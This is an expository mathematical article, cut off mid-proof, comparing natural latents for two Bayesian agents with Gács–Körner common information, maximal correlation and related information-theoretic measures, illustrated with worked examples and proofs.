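# Natural Latents Compared with Common Information, Sufficient Statistics and Redundancy Measures

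## Two agents, the same predictions, different latents

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model uses to explain data. For example, psychologists explain test scores by a general ability, and physicists explain the readings of two thermometers in one room by a temperature. Two models can assign the same probability to every possible observation and still use different latents, so the data do not determine which latents to use. This raises the question of what, if anything, the latents of two such models must have in common.

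The theory of natural latents is a recent answer, but related ideas are older. Since the 1920s, statisticians have used sufficient statistics, which summarize data without losing any information about an unknown quantity. Information theorists defined two rival notions of "common information" in the 1970s. Since 2010, work on partial information decomposition has tried to measure how much the information that several sources give about a target overlaps. Each approach gives an account of what two dependent variables share, and these accounts can disagree even for a distribution over two bits.

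*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two Bayesian agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models give the same joint distribution to two observables, X1 and X2, which could be, for example, measurements at two places or times. Alice's model also contains a latent ΛA, and Bob's a latent ΛB. In each model, X1 and X2 are independent given the latent. The question is when Alice can be certain, without knowing which latent Bob uses, that ΛA is a function of ΛB, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could compute hers.

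Wentworth and Lorell connect this with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's worry that theories with the same testable consequences may have radically different internal structures. With a guarantee that certain concepts carry over between such theories, scientists would know which concepts will survive into a successor theory, and people would know when one of their concepts has a counterpart inside an AI system. Alice and Bob may disagree about the rest of the world, but they must agree on how to divide what they see into X1 and X2.

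### Two small distributions and four quantities

The first example is a shared bit with private noise. Let S, N1 and N2 be independent fair bits, and let X1 = (S, N1) and X2 = (S, N2). Both observables contain S, and each also contains a noise bit that is independent of the other observable.

The second example is the noisy binary pair. X1 is a fair bit, and X2 is a copy of it that flips with probability p = 0.1. The outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 0.45, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have probability 0.05.

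Entropy, H(X) = Σ p(x) log2(1/p(x)), is the average number of bits it takes to specify X. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, and a bit that equals 1 with probability 0.1 has an entropy of 0.469 bits.

Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the entropy that X still has after one learns Y, averaged over the values of Y. In the noisy binary pair, H(X2|X1) = 0.469, because X2 differs from X1 with probability 0.1 whatever X1 is. Conditional entropy is zero exactly when X is a function of Y, so it also measures how far X is from being a function of Y.

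Mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, and it is symmetric in X and Y. It is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits for the noisy binary pair and 2 − 1 = 1 bit for the shared bit with private noise. *Synergy, Redundancy and Common Information* (2015) interprets it as the most bits that can be saved by compressing X and Y together instead of separately.

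Conditional mutual information, I(X;Y|Z) = H(X|Z) − H(X|Y,Z), measures the dependence that remains between X and Y once Z is known. It is zero exactly when X and Y are independent given Z, as X1 and X2 are given S in the first example. Conditioning can also create dependence. Two independent fair bits have zero mutual information, but given their exclusive-or (whether they differ), each bit determines the other, so their conditional mutual information is 1 bit.

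None of these quantities is ever negative, and conditioning on more never raises an entropy. The only other tool that the proofs below need is the chain rule, which splits the information that a pair carries into two steps:

I(X,Z;Y|W) = I(Z;Y|W) + I(X;Y|Z,W).

### Mediators, redunds and natural latents

A latent Λ is a *mediator* if X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. Its mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ), the dependence between X1 and X2 that remains given Λ. The bias of a die mediates between two batches of rolls, because the rolls are independent once the bias is known. X1 is also a mediator, though a trivial one, because X2 adds no information about X1 once X1 is known.

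A *redund* is a latent Λ that each observable determines alone, so that Λ = f1(X1) and Λ = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a bicycle's colour in a photograph, which one can read from any one of several small patches. The approximate version allows an error of H(Λ|X1) for the first observable and H(Λ|X2) for the second. Makarychev and Makarychev's *Conditionally independent random variables* used this condition earlier, describing how to extract common information from two sequences by searching for a variable with small conditional entropy given each of them.

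A *natural latent* is a mediator that is also a redund. The standard physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where the observables are two well-separated chunks of the gas. Either chunk is enough to estimate the temperature well, and given the temperature, the detailed states of the chunks are very nearly independent. Natural latents in practice are also approximate, meeting both the mediator and redund conditions to within small errors.

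In the March 2025 draft of their paper, Wentworth and Lorell used a second version of the redundancy error. They required only that, given one observable, the other add no information about the latent, rather than that each observable determine the latent. The error is then I(Λ;X2|X1) for the first observable and I(Λ;X1|X2) for the second. This is the *stochastic* version, and the one with conditional entropies is the *deterministic* version. The stochastic error is never larger, since I(Λ;X2|X1) cannot exceed H(Λ|X1), and it can be far smaller. For example, adding the result of an unrelated coin flip to any natural latent leaves the stochastic errors unchanged but raises each deterministic error by one bit.

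The table gives the errors in bits for several latents on the two examples. R is an unrelated fair coin, and ⊕ means exclusive-or. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the error from X1 and the second is the error from X2.

| Distribution | Latent | Mediation error | Deterministic redundancy errors | Stochastic redundancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit, private noise | a constant | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
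| Shared bit, private noise | S | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shared bit, private noise | (S, R) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Shared bit, private noise | X1 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Shared bit, private noise | (S, N1⊕N2) | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Noisy binary pair | a constant | 0.531 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Noisy binary pair | X1 | 0 | 0, 0.469 | 0, 0.469 |

In the first example, S is an exact natural latent. The row for (S, N1⊕N2) shows that adding information to a mediator can stop it from being a mediator. The observables are independent given S, but anyone who also knows whether the two noise bits differ can infer each observable from the other. In the noisy binary pair, neither of the two latents in the table has zero for both errors.

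### A mediator determines every redund

The main theorem concerns two latents on the same observables, a mediator Λ and a redund Λ′. It states that Λ determines Λ′. The intuition is that of a pipe. X1 and X2 can depend on each other only by way of Λ, and both of them determine Λ′, so everything there is to know about Λ′ must have come through Λ as well. With errors allowed, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ mediation error of Λ + 2 × redundancy error of Λ′,

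where the redundancy error is the larger of H(Λ′|X1) and H(Λ′|X2). Wentworth and Lorell prove it by manipulating diagrams of Bayesian networks. The chain rule gives the same bound in three steps.

1. By the definition of conditional mutual information, H(Λ′|Λ) = I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + H(Λ′|Λ,X1). The last term is at most H(Λ′|X1), since it conditions on more.
2. A pair carries at least as much information as either of its members, so I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ).
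3. By the chain rule, I(Λ′,X2;X1|Λ) = I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|Λ,X2). The last term is at most H(Λ′|Λ,X2), which is at most H(Λ′|X2).

Adding up,

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + H(Λ′|X1) + H(Λ′|X2),

and the theorem follows. If all three terms on the right are zero, Λ′ is a function of Λ.

Keeping the two redundancy errors separate can give a tighter bound. In the noisy binary pair, let Λ be X2, an exact mediator, and let Λ′ be X1, a rather poor redund with errors of 0 and 0.469 bits. The bound with separate errors is 0.469 bits, which is exactly H(X1|X2), so it can't be improved in general. The version with the factor of two gives 0.938 bits.

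Wentworth and Lorell work through a less artificial case. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which is the face that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is an approximate redund because the first batch determines it and its conditional entropy given the second batch is about 0.058 bits. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in real doubt only if the bias is within 0.03 of one half. This has a prior probability of 0.06, and the median's entropy is then about one bit, which gives about 0.06 bits overall. The theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits, or 0.058 bits when the errors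 are treated separately.

If the conditional entropy H(Λ′|Λ) is small, some function of Λ gives the right value of Λ′ with high probability. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, a post that sets out the deterministic theory, does not equate the two conditions, but this direction is quick to prove. For each value of Λ, the entropy of Λ′ is at least log2(1/q), where q is the probability of the most likely value of Λ′. Averaging over Λ and using the convexity of −log2 shows that the best guess of Λ′ from Λ is right with probability at least 2 to the power −H(Λ′|Λ). In Carol's case, that is at least 96 per cent.

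A variable that is easy to guess doesn't necessarily have low entropy. For example, a variable that equals zero with probability 0.999 and is otherwise a random string of 5,000 bits has an entropy of about 5 bits. With distributions like this, it also matters that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the observables, because the same latent can have redundancy errors several bits apart under two models whose predictions differ only about a one-in-a-thousand event.

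The theorem involves both Λ and Λ′, but neither agent's model contains both. Alice's model fixes how ΛA depends on the observables and Bob's fixes how ΛB does, but the two models together leave open any further dependence between the latents. This does not affect the deterministic version of the theorem. The right-hand side of its bound consists of one quantity from the mediator's model and two from the redund's, so the bound holds for every joint distribution consistent with both models.

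The stochastic version needs a further assumption. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, let Λ′ be an unrelated fair coin R, and let Λ = R⊕X1. Λ on its own is independent of the observables, so conditioning on it leaves them independent of each other, and Λ is an exact mediator. R has no stochastic redundancy error. But Λ does not determine R, and it does not even screen R off from the observables, because Λ and R together determine X1. In their March 2025 draft, Wentworth and Lorell therefore added the assumption that the two agents' latents are independent given the observables. Alice can always ensure this by replacing her latent with a new one drawn from its distribution given X1 and X2, using fresh randomness.

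Under that assumption, conditioning on Λ as well cannot raise I(Λ′;X1|X2), and the three-step proof goes through to

I(Λ′;X1,X2|Λ) ≤ I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2) + I(Λ′;X2|X1).

The conclusion is weaker than before. In the exact case, Λ contains all the information Λ′ has about the observables, but Λ′ may also include noise that Λ does not determine. Whether a function of the observables can always replace such a noisy latent with comparable error is a separate, hard question. Below, "redundancy error" means deterministic redundancy error.

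### Smallest mediator, largest redund

Three corollaries follow by putting a natural latent Λ into one role or the other.

Λ is a redund, so every mediator determines it. This makes Λ the minimal mediator, meaning that another agent's explanation of X1 and X2 contains at least the information in Λ. If the other agent's mediator has mediation error δ, the conditional entropy of Λ given that mediator is at most δ plus twice the redundancy error of Λ.

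Λ is also a mediator, so it determines every redund, meaning anything that can be determined from X1 alone and also from X2 alone. Λ is therefore the maximal redund. The bound here is the mediation error of Λ plus twice the redundancy error of the other latent.

If two latents are both natural, each determines the other, so they differ at most in the names of their values. If they are only approximately natural, the conditional entropy of either one given the other is at most the other's mediation error plus twice the first one's redundancy error. *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* concludes that a natural latent is an obvious thing for two agents to name, since both can arrive at it without consulting each other.

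In the first example, the mediators S, X1 and (S, N1, N2) have entropies of 1, 2 and 3 bits, and all three determine S. The redunds are the functions of S, which are either constants or relabellings of S. An agent who uses 1 − S has the same latent with its two values swapped.

### When Alice can be certain

Suppose that Alice and Bob agree on the distribution of X1 and X2, and that their latents, ΛA and ΛB, are both exact mediators. Then ΛA is a function of ΛB, whichever exact mediator Bob uses, if and only if ΛA is a natural latent.

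Sufficiency is the minimality corollary. If ΛA is natural it is a redund, Bob's latent is a mediator, and a mediator determines every redund.

Alice's latent ΛA must be natural if it is to be a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator he chooses. Bob could choose X1, which is a mediator, so ΛA must be a function of X1. He could also choose X2, so ΛA must be a function of X2 as well. A latent that is a function of each observable alone is a redund, and ΛA is a mediator by assumption, so it is natural. This necessity argument relies on letting Bob use X1 as an explanation of X1 and X2, which is arguably unrealistic. If he chose only more reasonable latents, Alice might have more options, but she would need to know something about his choice to use them, and the theorem assumes she does not.

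Both directions also hold approximately, but their bounds differ by a factor of two. If Alice can guarantee that ΛA has a conditional entropy of at most ε given any exact mediator, then H(ΛA|X1) and H(ΛA|X2) are both at most ε, because Bob's latent could be X1 or X2, as before. Conversely, redundancy errors of at most ε guarantee a conditional entropy of at most 2ε. If Bob's latent mediates between the observables only approximately, its mediation error is added to the 2ε.

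In the first example, if Alice uses S, her latent can be recovered from Bob's even when his look nothing like hers. Suppose Bob stores two bits, N1 and S⊕N1. Each is independent of S, so inspecting them one at a time would reveal nothing about Alice's latent. Together they are equivalent to X1, which is a mediator, and their exclusive-or is S. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is easy to find. If Alice instead uses X1 as her latent, she explains the observables just as well, but when Bob uses S, one bit of her latent cannot be recovered from his, because S does not reveal N1.

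The sufficiency half of the proof shows that any redund is a function of every mediator, even if the redund is not itself a mediator. The converse also holds, because Bob could choose X1 or X2 as his mediator, and a latent that is a function of each is a redund. We can call such a latent *guaranteed*, since every agent who fully explains the observables has it. In the exact case, the largest guaranteed latent is the Gács–Körner common part. According to *Efficient Coding for Multi-source Networks using Gács-Körner Common Information* (2016), its entropy reaches I(X1;X2) exactly when X1 and X2 are independent given it, which is when it is natural.

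The noisy binary pair fails this test. A redund would need functions with f1(X1) = f2(X2) in every possible outcome, and all four outcomes are possible. Outcomes (0,0) and (0,1) require f2(0) = f2(1), and outcomes (0,0) and (1,0) require f1(0) = f1(1), so the redund is a constant, which leaves all 0.531 bits of dependence unexplained. The pair therefore has no exact natural latent, and Alice has no exact explanation of it that is certain to be a function of Bob's. If she uses X1 and he uses X2, both latents explain everything they observe, but each agent still has 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the other's latent.

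## Gács–Körner common information: what both observers can compute with certainty

The noisy binary pair has no redund except a constant, because all four outcomes are possible and each outcome forces the two functions to agree. The same reasoning finds every exact redund for any pair of observables, using only a list of which values can occur together. Péter Gács and János Körner introduced the resulting quantity in "Common information is far less than mutual information" (*Problems of Control and Information Theory*, 1973).

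### The definition

Suppose two observers know the joint distribution of X1 and X2. One sees only X1, the other sees only X2, and they cannot communicate. Each writes down a symbol, and the two symbols must match every time. They could always write the same fixed symbol, but that would carry no information, so they try to make the entropy of the matching symbol as large as possible. dit's *Gács-Körner Common Information*, a page in the documentation of a software library for information theory, presents the idea as a game of this kind. The highest entropy the observers can reach is the Gács–Körner common information:

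K(X1;X2) = max H(V), over all V such that V = f1(X1) = f2(X2).

The condition on V is the definition of an exact redund, so K is the entropy of the most informative exact redund.

In Gács and Körner's original definition, the observers see long sequences of independent draws and may disagree with a probability that shrinks to zero as the sequences grow. K is the number of matching bits they can get per draw. Tan (2021), in *Common Information and Non-Interactive Correlation Distillation*, reproduces this definition from a 1975 paper by Aaron Wyner. Although it is more permissive, Gács and Körner proved that both definitions give the same number.

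### Building the common part from a graph

In the following distribution, each observable has four values. The entries are probabilities in sixteenths.

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 = 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| X1 = 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X1 = 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

We can find the redunds by drawing a dot for each value of X1 and each value of X2, and connecting two dots with a line if those values can occur together. The graph for this table has two separate pieces, or connected components. The "low" component contains the values 1 and 2 of both observables, and the "high" component contains the values 3 and 4. Two values can be in the same component without ever occurring together. For example, X1 = 2 never occurs with X2 = 1, but a path connects them through X2 = 2 and X1 = 1.

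Let G be the label of the component that contains the outcome. Every possible outcome corresponds to a line, and both ends of a line are in the same component. The first observer can therefore read G from X1 and the second from X2, and they always agree, so G is an exact redund.

Every exact redund Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) is a function of G. Each line joins two values that can occur together, so f1 and f2 must agree at its ends. Λ keeps the same value along any path of lines, so it has a single value on each component. It follows that K = H(G). In the table, the low component has probability 12/16 and the high component has probability 4/16, so K = 0.811 bits. G is the *Gács–Körner common part* of X1 and X2.

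A simple search finds the components of a larger table. It starts from any value, marks every value connected to it by a line, and repeats from the newly marked values until there are no more to mark. These values form one component, and the search starts again from an unmarked value to find the next. The order of the rows and columns doesn't affect the result, so the search also works when they are shuffled and the blocks are no longer visible.

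The search must ignore pairs with zero probability. The dit documentation gives an example with four outcomes of probability 1/8 that form a 2-by-2 block and two isolated outcomes of probability 1/4. These make three components, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so K = 1.5 bits. If the user doesn't restrict the software to possible outcomes, it includes all 16 combinations of values, and the common part becomes trivial.

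Ahlswede and Körner (2006) use conditional probabilities to reach the same components in *On Common Information and Related Characteristics of Correlated Information Sources*, a manuscript from 1974. Their construction amounts to a random walk that starts at a value of X1 and alternates between drawing X2 from its distribution given the current X1 and drawing X1 from its distribution given the current X2. The walk can reach every value in its component but can never leave it. The only features of the starting point that the walk always preserves are therefore G and functions of G.

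### Redunds that contain noise

The definition of K covers only latents that each observable determines completely, whereas the stochastic redundancy condition also allows latents that retain some randomness given the observables.

For example, let Λ be a coin flip whose bias depends on the component in the table above. The coin is fair if the outcome is low and comes up heads with probability 0.9 if the outcome is high. Neither observable determines the flip, but either one gives the exact probability of heads. Both stochastic redundancy errors are therefore zero, and each deterministic error is 0.867 bits.

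A noisy latent of this kind cannot capture more of what the observables have in common than G does. By the *double Markov property*, if I(Λ;X2|X1) = 0 and I(Λ;X1|X2) = 0, then Λ is independent of the pair (X1, X2) given G.

The proof follows the same paths through the graph:

1. Take any pair of values x1 and x2 that can occur together. Since X2 adds nothing about Λ once X1 is known, P(λ|x1,x2) = P(λ|x1).
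2. Since X1 adds nothing once X2 is known, P(λ|x1,x2) = P(λ|x2).
3. The two ends of every line therefore give the same probability distribution for Λ, so this distribution stays the same along any path and across a whole component.
4. Anyone who knows the component already has this distribution, and the exact values of X1 and X2 add nothing to it.

Ahlswede and Körner prove this in their manuscript, and it is Problem 16.25 in Imre Csiszár and Körner's information theory textbook. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing Against Dependence* (2026) cites the textbook result as an equivalence. In terms of redunds, a latent has zero stochastic redundancy errors exactly when some deterministic redund screens it off from both observables.

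The property also limits how much a noisy redund can reveal about the observables. G is a function of the observables, so the chain rule gives

I(Λ;X1,X2) = I(Λ;G) + I(Λ;X1,X2|G) = I(Λ;G) ≤ K.

The biased coin carries about 0.10 bits of information about the observables, well below the limit of 0.811 bits. Any noisy redund likewise consists of some information about G and noise that has no further connection to X1 or X2.

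If the graph is connected, G is constant and K is zero, so any exact stochastic redund is independent of the observables. Allowing noise in the latent therefore doesn't help for the noisy binary pair, because its only exact redunds of either kind are constants and unrelated noise.

Statisticians know this case as the Intersection property of conditional independence. When the property holds, a variable that is independent of X1 given X2, and of X2 given X1, is independent of both together. The usual textbook condition is that every combination of values has positive probability. *On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) explains that the property also holds if the graph is connected, a weaker condition that statisticians, information theorists and algebraists each found independently. The low block of the table, taken on its own, meets only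 the weaker condition, because one of its four cells is impossible but its graph is still connected.

### What every agent must have

The guaranteed latents are those Alice can recover from Bob's latent whichever exact mediator he uses. Every exact redund is guaranteed, because an exact mediator determines every exact redund. Every guaranteed latent is also an exact redund, because Bob could use X1 or X2 as his mediator, so Alice must be able to recover the latent from either one. The graph shows that the exact redunds are exactly the functions of G, so the guaranteed latents are too.

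The graph also shows why any exact mediator, including Bob's latent, must determine G. Given any value λ of the mediator, the observables are independent, so every value of X1 that is still possible can occur with every value of X2 that is still possible. The graph therefore has a line between each of these X1 values and each of these X2 values, which puts them all in one component. Since G labels the component, λ determines G.

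The low block is not a rectangle, because X1 = 2 and X2 = 1 cannot occur together. Any exact mediator must divide it into at least two parts, and agents can do this in different ways. Alice might divide it by rows, which gives her latent the values "X1 = 1", "X1 = 2" and "high", while Bob divides it by columns, which gives his the values "X2 = 1", "X2 = 2" and "high". Both latents are exact mediators, and each has an entropy of 1.5 bits.

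Both agents know whether the outcome is low or high, but neither can always determine the other's latent. Half of the time, Bob's latent has the value "X2 = 2", and Alice's is then equally likely to be "X1 = 1" or "X1 = 2". On average, he has half a bit of uncertainty about her latent, and by symmetry she has half a bit about his. The mutual information between the two latents is 1 bit, but the most informative variable that both agents can compute with certainty is G, which has an entropy of 0.811 bits.

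In this sense, K bits is the most that all agents who explain the pair are guaranteed to share, though particular agents can share more. If Alice and Bob both use X1, they share all 1.75 bits of its entropy. But if she uses X1 and he uses X2, then by the definition of K, the information both can compute with certainty is at most K bits. Alice therefore cannot count on sharing more than K bits unless she knows something about Bob's choice.

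### When the common part is also a natural latent

A guaranteed latent need not explain the observables. A constant, for example, is guaranteed but explains nothing. An exact natural latent must be both guaranteed and a mediator, and G is the only candidate, up to a renaming of its values. A natural latent is a function of G because it is a redund, and it determines G because it is also a mediator.

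An exact natural latent therefore exists if and only if X1 and X2 are independent within each component. Wentworth and Lorell state this condition using a deterministic constraint, an equation f1(X1) = f2(X2) that always holds. X1 and X2 must be independent given the common value of f1(X1) and f2(X2). G is the most informative constraint of this kind.

The amount by which G falls short is easy to calculate. X1 determines G, so adding G to X1 changes nothing, and the chain rule gives

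I(X1;X2) = I(X1,G;X2) = I(G;X2) + I(X1;X2|G).

X2 also determines G, so I(G;X2) = H(G) = K. The mediation error of G is therefore I(X1;X2) − K, which is zero exactly when G is a natural latent.

The 4-by-4 table has K = 0.811 bits, but its mutual information is 1 bit. The observables are independent within the high block, where all four cells are equally likely, but dependent within the low block. There, if X1 = 2, then X2 must be 2, but if X1 = 1, then X2 is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The dependence within the low block is 0.252 bits, and the block has probability 3/4, so 0.189 bits of dependence remain after conditioning on G.

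This table therefore has a positive K but no exact natural latent. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent reveals whether the outcome is low or high, but that distinction alone doesn't fully explain what she sees. If she adds enough detail to make her latent a mediator, she can no longer be certain that Bob's latent determines hers.

Spreading the low block's 12/16 evenly over its four cells, with 3/16 in each, gives the table a natural latent without changing K. The components and their probabilities stay the same, so K is still 0.811 bits. The observables are now independent within each block, so the mutual information falls to 0.811 bits and G is natural.

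There are two ways to check for a natural latent without calculating entropies. Boege describes one using matrices. We sort the table into blocks, one for each component, and check that each block has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of one another. In the original low block, the rows (4, 4) and (0, 4) fail this check.

The other check follows from a lemma in *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017). If K is less than I(X1;X2), some value of X1 can occur with two values of X2 that give different predictions about X1. The converse also holds, because those two values of X2 are in the same component, so X2 still carries information about X1 once G is known. One such comparison is enough to rule out an exact natural latent in the original table, because X1 = 1 can occur with X2 = 1, which makes X1 = 1 certain, or with X2 = 2, which leaves X1 =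 1 and X1 = 2 equally likely.

### One per cent of noise

K depends on the probabilities only through the components. Within a component, a pair of values has the same effect on K whether it occurs half the time or once in a million draws, as long as it can occur. K is therefore extremely sensitive to rare events.

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of it. Then suppose that, with some small probability, a fresh random bit replaces the copy. The fresh bit matches X1 half the time, so replacing 1 per cent of the copies makes X1 and X2 differ in 0.5 per cent of cases.

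| Copies replaced | Probability that X1 and X2 differ | K (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.714 |

Without noise, the graph has two components, a line from 0 to 0 and a line from 1 to 1. Any noise, even replacing one copy in a million, adds lines from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0, which join everything into a single component. K then falls from 1 bit to zero, although a little noise hardly changes the mutual information. With 1 per cent noise, the random walk keeps the same bit for 200 draws on average, but it always switches eventually, so the starting bit is not a permanent feature.

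K can also stay the same while the dependence changes a lot. Suppose both observables contain a shared fair bit S, and each also contains one half of a separate noisy binary pair with flip probability p. For every p strictly between 0 and 1, the components correspond to the two values of S, so K is 1 bit. But the mutual information rises from 1 bit at p = 0.5 to 1.531 bits at p = 0.1 and 1.955 bits at p = 0.005. At p = 0, K jumps to 2 bits.

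This makes K hard to estimate from data, because a pair of values that has not occurred may still be possible. With 1 per cent noise, 100 independent observations have about a 61 per cent chance of containing no disagreement between X1 and X2. An analyst who then treated the missing pairs as impossible would estimate K at about 1 bit, when it is actually zero. Conversely, if a cautious Bayesian's model gives every combination of values some positive probability, K is zero in that model, however strongly the observables depend on each other.

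For Alice and Bob, a K of zero means only that no latent except a constant is guaranteed *with certainty*. They may still have much in common. With 1 per cent noise, X1 is an approximate redund, because X1 determines itself exactly and its conditional entropy given X2 is only 0.045 bits. The approximate version of the theorem that a mediator determines every redund implies that the conditional entropy of X1 given any exact mediator is also at most 0.045 bits. So if Bob's latent is an exact mediator, someone who knew it could guess X1 correctly at least 96 per cent of the time. The original bit is almost guaranteed, but K is still zero because it makes no allowance for error.

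Information theorists disagreed about whether this sensitivity disqualifies K as a measure of common information. Wyner considered K in his 1975 paper but concluded that the approach did not work, and he proposed a measure based on mediators instead. Ahlswede and Körner conceded that a quantity that depends only on the zeros of the table may seem unsatisfactory at first, but they objected to Wyner's measure, partly because it can exceed the mutual information. They argued that asking for the one right notion is meaningless, since the answer depends on the coding problem. For Alice's problem as first posed, K is the right notion, because she wants to be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, and in the exact case K is the most information that such a latent can carry.

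## How far noise limits approximate agreement

K falls to zero at the slightest noise because it allows no errors. Observers could instead accept a small rate of disagreement, which works well when the noise is weak. They could also collect more data to average out the noise, but this helps only if a single hidden quantity underlies all the data.

Any latent that Alice can approximately recover from every exact mediator is an approximate redund, so both remedies amount to searching for approximate redunds. Any limit on these redunds therefore also limits what Alice and Bob can be sure of approximately sharing.

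### What small errors restore

Let X1 be a fair bit and X2 a copy of X1 that flips with probability 0.01. As with the slightly noisy copies in the previous section, K is zero even though X2 almost determines X1. X1 is a good approximate natural latent because its only error is a redundancy error of 0.081 bits from X2.

The same thing happens in larger systems with a slowly changing part. Wentworth and Lorell describe a Markov chain (a process whose next state depends only on its current one) that almost always conserves one component of its state while scrambling the rest. For example, suppose a particle wanders between two identical chambers, switching with probability 1 in 10,000 at each step. Let X1 be its exact position now and X2 its exact position 100 steps later.

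If every combination of positions is possible, K is zero. But the particle has about a 99 per cent chance of being in the same chamber at both times, so the starting chamber has a redundancy error of about 0.08 bits. If 100 steps are enough for the particle to wander all over its chamber, the starting chamber also explains nearly all the dependence between the two positions, which makes it an approximate natural latent.

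### Many independent noisy pairs

Now suppose the observers have n noisy pairs instead of one. X1 is a string of independent fair bits, U1 to Un, and X2 is a string V1 to Vn, where each Vi is a copy of Ui, flipped independently with probability p.

If the observers use their whole strings, the errors add up. With p = 0.01 and 100 pairs, X1 has a redundancy error of 8.1 bits, and the two strings are identical only 37 per cent of the time. The observers might do better by computing a well-chosen summary of their strings. But they can't rely on repetition, as a sender can when sending one bit many times through a noisy line, because no one chooses the bits here and each pair contains a fresh bit with its own noise.

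Gács and Körner's theorem on long sequences limits these summaries to K matching bits per pair if the probability of disagreement must shrink to zero as n grows, and K is zero here.

Maximal correlation rules out getting even one reliable shared bit from a million pairs, which a rate of zero bits per pair could still allow because one bit divided by a million is nearly zero.

### Maximal correlation

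The *maximal correlation* of X1 and X2 is the highest correlation that anyone can obtain by applying a real-valued function to each of them:

ρm(X1;X2) = sup corr(f(X1), g(X2)),

where f and g range over functions whose values have finite, non-zero variance. It is zero exactly when X1 and X2 are independent. For observables with finitely many values, it equals 1 exactly when K is positive. If f(X1) and g(X2) have a correlation of 1, then after rescaling they are always equal, which makes them a redund that isn't constant. Conversely, any such redund gives a correlation of 1 once its values have numerical labels.

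Every function of a bit is linear, so the maximal correlation of a single noisy binary pair is its ordinary correlation, r = 1 − 2p, which is 0.8 when p = 0.1.

The crucial property of maximal correlation is that it does not grow with the number of independent pairs. For noisy bits, a short calculation shows this:

1. Write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function f of X1 is then a weighted sum of products of its bits, with one weight fS for each set S of positions. Likewise, any function g of X2 has weights gS.
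2. The product of k bits of X1 has a correlation of r to the power k with the product of the same k bits of X2, because the k flips are independent. It has zero correlation with every other product.
3. The covariance of f(X1) and g(X2) is therefore the sum of fS × gS × r^|S| over all non-empty sets S. Since r^|S| is at most r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds this sum by r times the product of the two standard deviations.

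Therefore, no pair of functions has a correlation above r, and a single matching pair of bits has correlation exactly r. Tan states this property for independent copies of any pair of variables.

In 1975, Hans Witsenhausen used maximal correlation to bound how well two observers can agree on a bit. Suppose each observer computes a balanced bit, one that takes each value half the time. If the two bits differ with probability d, their correlation is 1 − 2d. This can't exceed the maximal correlation, 1 − 2p, so d is at least p. Private randomness doesn't help, because it can't raise the maximal correlation. Balancing only one of the bits doesn't help either.

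The simplest strategy, in which each observer reports only the first bit of their string, is therefore the best. The table compares the first bit with other balanced bits when p = 0.1.

| What each observer computes | Probability that the results differ |
|---|---|
| One bit, from the same position | 0.100 |
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 0.180 |
| Majority of three bits | 0.136 |
| Majority of a very long string | 0.205 |

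Taking a majority makes agreement less likely. The counts of ones and zeros in a long random string are usually close, and the noise flips enough bits to change the majority about a fifth of the time.

Unbalanced bits can match more often, but partly because they are nearly constant. Suppose each observer raises a flag with probability a. Witsenhausen's bound implies that when one flag is up, the other is down with probability at least (1 − a)(1 − r). With p = 0.1 and a = 0.01, this is 19.8 per cent. The flags rarely differ overall because both are usually down, but an observer who sees one go up can be at most 80.2 per cent sure that the other is up too.

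The exact optimum is also known for a = 1/4. Each observer should raise the flag when the first two bits are both 1. When one flag is up, the other is then up 81 per cent of the time. Tan presents a 2021 proof by himself and Lei Yu that no other pair of functions does better, however long the strings.

### How much of a latent the other observer must miss

Maximal correlation limits agreement on one bit, but a latent may contain many bits. A second inequality limits the redundancy error of a latent of any size whenever Alice computes Λ from X1, with or without private noise.

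The ordinary data-processing inequality says that processing cannot add information. X2 is a noisy copy of X1, so it cannot reveal more about Λ than X1 does. For noisy bits, a *strong* data-processing inequality also gives a fraction of the information that must be lost:

I(Λ;X2) ≤ (1 − 2p)² I(Λ;X1).

For one pair, U and V, suppose that a value of Λ gives U a probability of (1 + m)/2 of being 1. V then has a probability of (1 + rm)/2 of being 1. The information that this value gives about U is

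1 − h((1 + m)/2) = (m²/2 + m⁴/12 + m⁶/30 + …)/ln 2,

where h(q) is the entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability q. To get the information about V, we replace m with rm. This multiplies the first term by r² and each later term by a higher power of r, so the total is at most r² times as large. Averaging over the values of Λ gives the inequality for one pair.

The extension to n pairs takes three steps:

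1. By the chain rule, I(Λ;X2) is the sum of the terms I(Λ;Vi|V1,…,Vi−1).
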